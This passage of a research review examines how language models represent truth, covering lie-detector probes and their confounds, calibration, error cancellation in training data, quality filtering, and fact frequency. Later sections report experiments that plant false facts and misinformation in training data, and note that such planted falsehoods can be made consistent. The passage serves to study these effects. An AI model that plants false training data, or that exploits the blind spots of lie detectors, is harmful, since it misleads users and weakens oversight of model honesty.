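The success with fiction makes the results harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within Tolkien's novel. If a probe groups that sentence with a true statement about the boiling point of water, the probe may be detecting agreement with the standard texts on a subject rather than agreement with the world.

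Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several rival explanations separately. They collected 8,916 answers from three chat models. Half came from the ordinary assistant, and half came from the same models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A probe could separate these answers just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so the researchers also tested it with both answers placed after that instruction. They then built three sets of examples in which the false answer, not the true one, has some other property that a probe might have learned to detect:

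- For likelihood, the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes another false answer more probable than a true one.
- For a character's belief, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt leaves open whether the character ever says so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer has them and the true one has round brackets.

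The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the older designs and for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, separate instructions | Characters, same instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Similar facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
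| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows follow Marks and Tegmark's approach. They ranked true answers higher even when false ones were more probable, which largely answers the objection about likelihood. Compliance with instructions confused them much more, and they nearly always ranked a false answer in the required brackets above a true one in the wrong brackets. This may partly reflect post-training, which teaches chat models to follow instructions, and the study did not include base models.

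The new probe's training data combined simple facts with questions where the prompt instructed the model to answer falsely. On those questions the model assigned over 99% of the probability to the false answer, but the labels followed the facts, so the probe could not use likelihood or compliance as a shortcut. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. Some other confounding property probably remains, since on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

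A probe's failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, either. A probe trained only on examples where the model obeyed its instructions can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe may fail on new examples even though a different probe could read the truth from the same activations.

The objection about common opinion is still open. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, and nearly all modern text is probably correct on most of these too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing the objection because it uses false claims that people in an earlier era believed. The direction that separates these claims from other falsehoods is almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe is not just detecting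 that people once believed a claim. But past belief is a weak substitute for present consensus, and the paper acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood.

Models mix up related properties. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model, the directions for "this argument is valid" and "this conclusion is plausible" had an alignment of 0.53 to 0.64, while unrelated concepts stayed between −0.17 and 0.13. A decisive test of whether a model separates truth from opinion would need claims on which most current text is wrong and a few reliable sources are right. If no text contains any evidence against the common view, as with the secretly poisoned king, no amount of training on prediction could produce separate directions for truth and opinion.

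### Do base models represent their own uncertainty?

Calibration provides another kind of evidence, one that requires no access to activations. If the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right, the model has some information about the limits of its own knowledge. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied this in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

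Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer questions freely, then showed them a proposed answer and asked whether it was true. The models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true, but their estimates were still informative. When the researchers kept only the questions where the largest model gave its answer more than a 50% chance of being true, its accuracy rose on trivia, arithmetic and programming.

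In a third experiment, the researchers trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output could partly distinguish the mathematics and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, though its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. The predicted probability of a correct answer also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. To check whether the output had only learned which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

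Nakkiran and colleagues also found good calibration when models write free-form answers instead of choosing a letter. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question. The result held even for base models with under a billion parameters. A small model gets more answers wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower by about the right amount.

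Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that a model can correct its own overconfidence during pretraining only if it has information about how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first word. They tested this by training a small add-on to output that distribution from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models whose add-ons did this best were also the best calibrated. When base models wrote out their working first, the final answer was hard to predict at the start, and calibration was worse. Unexpectedly, the models were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too few of the 50 attempts.

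None of these base models was trained with rewards for correct answers, so their calibration supports the claim that learning to predict text gives a model information about which answers are correct, at least where most writers give the right answer.

### Having the answer and giving it

Users often don't see that information. A base model's uncertainty shows up in how much 50 answers to the same question differ, but a user normally sees only one, which may show no doubt. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't fully solve this. In an experiment that *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews, models answered a question, stated their confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while the token probabilities tracked correctness. Other work in the same review found that a model can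 encode the right answer while it generates a wrong one.

This gap is unsurprising, because a model trained to predict text can lower its loss by using knowledge of the truth to predict false text. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model than their miniature network. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet after two false sentences, the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of the next sentence was less than a quarter of what it was after true ones. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "true", that probability tended to recover, even with the false sentences still in the prompt.

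Such a push doesn't reliably correct a model's mistakes. Ying and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The push made almost no difference when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer.

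## Can a model be more accurate than the text it learned from?

A model that copies its training distribution perfectly and answers by sampling from it is right as often as the text is. With greedy decoding, it can be right more often if the writers made different mistakes. It can also be right more often if people write mostly about what they know. In both cases, how the errors are distributed in the text matters at least as much as how many there are.

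### How errors cancel

Suppose 1,000 people answer the same question, and 400 of them are right. The other 600 are split among six wrong answers, with 100 people giving each. The right answer is then the most common one, although most people are wrong. But if all 600 make the same mistake, as in the example of Australia's capital, the most common answer is false.

An ideal predictor reproduces these proportions, so its accuracy depends on the decoding method. (Each answer counts as one token here.)

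| How the 60% of wrong answers divide | Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among six wrong answers | 40% right | 73% right | 100% right |
| All on one wrong answer | 40% right | 31% right | 0% right |

Greedy decoding helps in the first case and hurts in the second. If a share $a$ of the writers are right and the rest divide evenly among $m$ wrong answers, greedy decoding gives the right answer whenever $a > 1/(m+1)$. It is enough for 15% of writers to be right when there are six wrong answers, but more than half must be right when there is only one wrong answer.

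List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the corresponding result for elections. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. When the probabilities are close, this takes many voters. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right option wins outright in 41% of elections with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001. Errors should therefore cancel better on questions that many people have written about than on obscure ones.

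Text on the web often violates the assumption of independence. If an encyclopedia prints a wrong date and 500 websites copy it, the corpus contains 501 votes for that date, all from one mistake. *Jury Theorems* calls the assumption "highly problematic" even when voters don't communicate. Voters who have never met may have learned from the same faulty textbook.

When errors are independent, they can cancel out so well that a model is accurate even though most of its training labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in every 101 were therefore right, compared with about 10 if all had been random, yet the best network classified over 90% of new digits correctly. When the researchers made some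 wrong labels more common than others, accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. Like greedy decoding, such a network picks the most probable output.

### Chess models trained on weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in models that predict sequences. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on game records from Lichess, a free chess website. Each record is a string of moves followed by the result. The models learned to predict the next character, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its own rating.

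At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, the first two models both reached about 1500. The first was therefore some 500 points stronger than the best players it had learned from. The models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the paper's theory predicts. Suppose that each of $k$ players is equally likely to have made the move in any given position. The ideal predictor then plays the average of their moves, and its expected score $R$ is

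$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player } i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{player } i).$$

Plain sampling can't beat the best player, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Sampling at a lower temperature can, because it shifts probability from individual blunders to the moves that many players agree on.

Most of the gain came from relatively few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, a near-zero temperature raised the weakest-trained model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the increase was more than five percentage points. A weak player may play sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

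The third model's rating did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less. On this view, a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. The variety of moves they measured in common positions fell from the 1000 dataset to the 1300 and again to the 1500. That fits the explanation but hardly proves it, since there were only three models and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

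Zhang and colleagues also caution that, although the success shows that low temperature can remove errors, it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Writers who know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied facts instead of chess. They simulated writers in a fictional world, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from 100 such writers. With greedy decoding, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers'.

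When most people share a misconception, taking the most common answer doesn't help, but a model can still be more accurate than the people it learned from if experts write most of the text in their own fields. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about cryptography, a model that samples from what it learned is right at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is more accurate than either writer, without changing the temperature. The proof from the chess study doesn't apply here because the two writers aren't equally likely to have answered a given question.

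Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated writers who knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough writers, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know. This condition is easy to meet for tax law, which few people discuss casually, but much harder to meet for health myths and conspiracy theories, which attract many writers who know little about them.

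A model can also combine facts from different writers. In a further experiment, each question took two steps, and no single writer knew the facts for both. The full answers appeared nowhere in the training text, so the model could not choose among existing ones. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

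### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

All these gains depend on the right answer having some statistical advantage, either because it is the most common one or because the people who know it write more. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (later revised as *Truth as a Compression Artifact*), Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when right and wrong answers are equally common by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

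One problem asks for a simpler form of $3(2x+5) - 4x$, which is $2x + 15$. Some corpora contain random errors, such as a slip in the last step that gives $2x + 11$. Others contain coherent errors, which all follow one false rule. If the rule is $a(b+c) = ab + c$, every bracket in the corpus is expanded that way, and the answer given for this problem is $2x + 5$.

The first version of the paper mainly counted how often a model gave the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when errors are random. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 50% and, because it can't predict which of five slips will occur, give each slip 10%. The right answer is then five times as probable as any one wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the right one. If the error is coherent, the only wrong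 answer gets the whole 50%. The test would therefore show a difference between random and coherent errors even in a model with no preference for correct answers.

The revised version adds up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}.$$

With this correction, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores 50% with either kind of error. In the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, the right answer beat a single random error in 87.4% of comparisons, but its summed share was only 59.0%. The right answer had no advantage over coherent errors.

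The table shows the results by size. The second corpus contains each problem only once, solved either correctly or wrongly.

| Parameters | Share, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, coherent errors, second corpus | Greedy accuracy, random errors | Greedy accuracy, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
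| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The shares in the first column are very low because small models can't yet do the mathematics well and assign some probability to many wrong answers, not because they favor errors. In a related test, even models trained without false solutions scored only 64.1% at the smallest size, compared with 99.7% at the largest. On the main corpus, the preference for correct answers therefore appears only at 86 million parameters.

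For the greedy scores, the models attempted 500 problems and algebra software checked the answers. The gap at the largest size, 52.8% against 35.5%, is wider than the gap in the shares. Greedy decoding benefits from the same splitting that distorted the original measure, since the right answer can be the most probable one without having more than half the probability. That makes it a poor test of whether training favours truth, but users still get more correct answers.

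### Which errors survive

When errors are coherent, models usually give a higher probability to answers from the more common system. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models rated the false answer as more probable than the right one in 72% of comparisons. When 80% of the solutions followed it, they did so in 90% of comparisons. These figures need no correction because each problem has only one wrong answer.

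Random errors are less damaging even when they are in the majority. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on one correct solution and four different random errors per problem. Correct solutions made up 20% of the total, but their summed share was 36.1%. In the same experiment with one error per problem, they made up 50% and their summed share was 56.3%. So the advantage didn't shrink as the number of errors increased, though Krestnikov doesn't claim that it grew.

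To test whether random errors are weak because they are random or because the model can't predict them, Krestnikov varied how the wrong answers to arithmetic problems were chosen, but always measured the right answer's share against the same full set of possible errors. In one corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, which is a pattern a model can learn. For example, a 3 might mean that the result was 20 too high. For a model with 474 million parameters, the right answer's share was 43.4% with these errors, compared with 54.9% with random ones. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in a way that no model learned, the share was 54.8%.

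This suggests that training leaves predictable errors in place, simple or not. But a share below 50% doesn't prove that the model had come to favour the false system. It still gave the right answer more probability than the wrong answer the pattern selected, 65.1% to 34.9%, and it may just have become less confident in its arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with.

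One result from another series of experiments doesn't fit. When the false rule used a single fixed constant, the right answer had a share of 55.6% in a model with 86 million parameters, even though the rule was perfectly consistent. Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule explains this.

That series was meant to support the paper's original theory that training favours the shortest description of the data. Truth would then gain an advantage as the false system became more complicated. The first version seemed to confirm this, because the right answer's success against a single wrong answer rose from 46.6% to 88.3% as the number of false rules rose from one to ten. But the right answer's summed share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and two others. One was that coherent errors push the right answer below chance, which turned out to happen because the false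 solutions were shorter. The other was that the preference for truth over random errors exists at every model size.

The contrast between random and coherent errors holds in larger models of a newer design, up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 56.6% and 49.3%. However, the share with random errors was only 51.2% in a 413-million-parameter model of the older design, so the preference may depend partly on the design. All the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all the evidence comes from formal mathematics, where a researcher can list every possible error. For ordinary text, the safest conclusion is that the prediction objective does not reliably remove a falsehood that is consistent and as common as the truth, and that anyone who plants false documents in training data can make them consistent.

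Tests of finished models suggest that both kinds of error occur in practice. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) checked whether models repeat a mistake when the prompt changes. They mostly did on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, but their errors varied much more on Med-HALT, a medical test, as if they were guessing. Taking the most common of several answers should help more with errors like the medical ones.

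Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied mistakes that come from a single official source. The European Union sometimes publishes a law with an error and corrects it later, but copies of the first version remain online. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections of this kind. When a model committed to one version, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. On one rule about plastics that touch food, all five models repeated the original error. The evidence is limited because 45% is close to chance, an AI system judged the answers, and Gracia could not trace them to particular training data. Gracia also co-founded a company that makes related tools. When the question showed both versions with dates and labels, the four larger models chose the corrected one at least 99% of the time.

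### Errors in the experts' solutions

Recent models can be right where the experts who wrote the answer key were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the reference solutions. When the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own work, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

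Errors in answer keys are common in this field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed a 50-question test on condensed matter theory and found that 30 items had faults in the question or the reference solution.

Astra's success is weak evidence of what pretraining alone can achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits advances in reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. In the physics test, the model also worked at its maximum reasoning effort and could write and run programs to check calculations, even without web access. All five systems that Chandra and colleagues tested had such tools, and none was a base model, so we can't tell from the results how much pretraining contributed.

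To correct these errors, Astra had to work out the answers rather than pick the most common ones in its training text. The problems were new, and as far as Chandra and colleagues know, no answers to them were publicly available, so the training text probably contained no earlier solutions to choose from. Text prediction may still have supplied much of the physics Astra used, since it did nearly as well without looking anything up.

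## How strongly does the quality of training data affect accuracy?

Developers typically discard most of the web text they collect and train on the pages that a program rates as high in quality. This filtering usually raises test scores. But "quality" covers at least five properties: the statements are true, the writing is clear, the subjects are relevant to the questions people ask, each fact is repeated often enough for a model to learn it, and there is little filler. Most experiments change several of these at once, and few change how accurate the text is.

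### What quality filters select

In many filters, a large language model rates a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scores the rest of the corpus. The scores therefore depend on what the large model is told to look for. *QuRating* (2024) had a model compare pairs of texts on writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. On facts and trivia, the model was told to choose the text that "contains more facts and trivia", preferably obscure ones, so a page of invented trivia could be rated higher. Factual correctness is an unusual criterion, though it is one of the eleven in *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025). According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), merely rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score enough to get it into the training data.

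Other filters skip the ratings and use a classifier that learns to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)},$$

where $p_T(x)$ is the page's probability in the trusted collection and $p_W(x)$ its probability on the web. A page can score well because it is unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't very typical of the trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected this way. Stricter filtering generally improved their answers to school science questions, but it sometimes made them worse at predicting the trusted collection itself.

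Nait Saada and colleagues also used a stricter test of whether the score measures quality. If some text is cleaner, a model trained on it should do better, even on dirty text, than a model trained on the dirty text. They found this pattern with mixtures of clean and deliberately degraded documents, but not with the filter's selections. They concluded that the filter captures something closer to style or subject than to quality.

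### How much filtering helps

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a dataset produced by the best-known educational filter. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings cut a corpus of 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The researchers then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on each corpus, using 350 billion tokens each time so that both runs took the same compute. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%. It raised the score on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. The filter also shifted the subject matter towards education and history and away from entertainment, business and travel, so some of the gain probably comes from the text being more relevant to exams.

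In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the model and training recipe fixed and changed only the text. Their best classifier selected pages resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Selecting pages resembling Wikipedia instead lowered the average score on 22 general tests from 41.0 to 35.7, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and lowered the MMLU score from 29.2% to 27.0%. Selecting pages that resembled the more carefully checked source therefore made the model less accurate. The table compares the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with FineWeb-Edu for models with 7 billion parameters.

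| Training text | Tokens | General tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

On MMLU, the better filter raised scores about as much as doubling the training. But the ranking depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset and found that FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on two tests of common sense.

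Which training data produces the more accurate model can also depend on the knowledge test used. In *DataMan* (2025), a model trained on the pages with the most consistent style answered 7.2% of the questions in a recall test exactly right, compared with 2.4% for one trained on the pages requiring the most expertise. On MMLU, the first model scored 25.1% and the second 26.3%, though both scores are close to guessing.

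Newer filters still beat random selection. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens and found a significant improvement on eight common tests. But the best filter keeps more text as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected text for its relevance to particular tests. It predicted that, for training with $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, it would be best to keep the top 10% of one web corpus and the top 30% of another.

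With enough compute, models may learn best from unfiltered data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five filters on about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest kept 2.1% of the tokens. Unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters after enough training. Larger models even benefited from additional pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together.

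Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on three cleaner collections of text, and loss is not the same as factual accuracy. Their result also depends on a great deal of compute. They estimate that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

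### How often the text states a fact

A model's accuracy on a fact depends heavily on how many training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained the full answer.

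People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed and hardly changed on those for which few had been, which suggests that training on relevant documents improves accuracy.

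More web text of the same kind would not help much with rare facts, because facts that are rare in one corpus are mostly rare in others too. Bigger models do better on these facts, but Kandpal and colleagues' trend line suggests that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about them competitively.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models:

- For OLMo, an open model trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it correctly.
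- *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models called nanochat on questions whose answers appear in FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy more than doubled between answers found in 1 to 5 documents and answers found in 51 or more. It also tended to rise with frequency when the prompt included a text containing the answer.
- *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that for films and songs, the best predictor of accuracy was how often the question's subject and the answer occur together. At equal frequency, models did better when the answer was the main thing people associate with the subject, such as a film's director.
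- The form of a name matters too. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose with the frequency of the particular name in the question, though the frequency of the person or thing behind the name generally mattered more.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched this learning happen. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into OLMo's pretraining and measured the probability of the new facts after every step. Each encounter raised the probability, which then declined as training moved on to other text. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then

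$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so each doubling of the time since the last encounter costs about the same share of the gain. A fact that returns often builds up probability faster than the model loses it. Chang and colleagues infer that a fact that returns too seldom may never reach the model's answers, however long the training lasts.

Varied wording helps the model keep what it learns. Ten identical copies of a passage raised the probability more at first than ten paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were about level. This is one reason to remove duplicates from a corpus while keeping different accounts of the same fact.

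*PretrainRL* (2026) goes further and argues that factual errors come mainly from how unevenly facts appear in the training data, rather than from noisy or polluted text. If the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears 1,000 times as often as the statement that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. This explains errors about rare facts well, including facts that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues link to a minimum rate of hallucination. It explains popular myths less well, because in those cases the common statement is false.

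### Useful facts among filler

Filler can take up room in a model that useful facts need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Details such as birth date, university and employer were chosen at random, which made it possible to calculate how much information a model had stored. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when they saw each fact 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

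They then mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. The junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. Training ran eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared as often as before. The table compares storage of the useful facts after this training with storage in a model trained on them 100 times without junk.

| The other seven-eighths of the text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Storage of useful facts |
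|---|---|---|
| Biographies that almost never recur | 100 | 20 times less |
| Biographies that almost never recur | 300 | 3 times less |
| Biographies that almost never recur | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| Biographies that almost never recur | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 biographies repeated many times | 100 | No loss |
| Rare biographies, with a tag on all useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
| Rare biographies, with a tag on all useful text | 300 | No loss |

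The twentyfold loss came from junk biographies that were no less true than the useful ones and differed only in appearing too rarely for the model to learn them, so false statements did not cause it. Highly repetitive filler did no harm, so the proportion of junk matters less than whether training keeps adjusting the model to fit it.

This may explain why Mohri and colleagues found so little damage from junk. Their junk documents were random strings, which a large model can recognise almost at once, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk looked exactly like the useful text. Adding a tag to the start of each useful passage removed most of the loss because it let the model distinguish the two. A web address such as wikipedia.org could do the same in a real corpus, without anyone labelling which sites are reliable.

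### What false text does

To measure the effect of truth itself, researchers have to change whether the training statements are true and keep everything else as similar as possible. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) did this in fine-tuning, a short period of further training. It compared removing statements that seemed false from the training examples with removing the same number at random. Models made the largest share of correct claims when the statements to remove were chosen using the model's own internal estimate of what was true.

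Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, instead added falsehoods to the training data. They further trained eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each altered fact, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. Control models were trained on the same text with the true capitals. In direct questions, the models trained on falsehoods gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. This test compares only two possible answers, so a model would not necessarily write the false one that often.

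The effect was much smaller when the models had to use the same facts in a game. Each of eight cards names a different city, and the eight include the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The table shows results for six of the eight models.

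| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked: control, then misinformed | True card picked: control, then misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
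| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

With all eight models, the program picked the false capital more often than it did with the controls, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap between the two measures arises because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side in 42.4% of games, compared with 27% to 29% for controls. That is still far from 100%, so the models seem to have learned the false sentence much better than its consequences.

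False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted answer. Gemma 2 picked the true card 26.4 points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often, because mixed answers often led to a third city. A model could also be damaged and still answer correctly when asked directly. With half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the true card to the false one in 63 games, and in 26 of them it still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

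Broad tests can miss these effects. After the training on false capitals, one model's MMLU score was 4.39 points lower than at the start but only 0.31 points lower than the control's, so nearly all of the decline came from the extra training itself rather than the falsehoods in it.

Real misinformation usually contains a story as well as a wrong fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave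 the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

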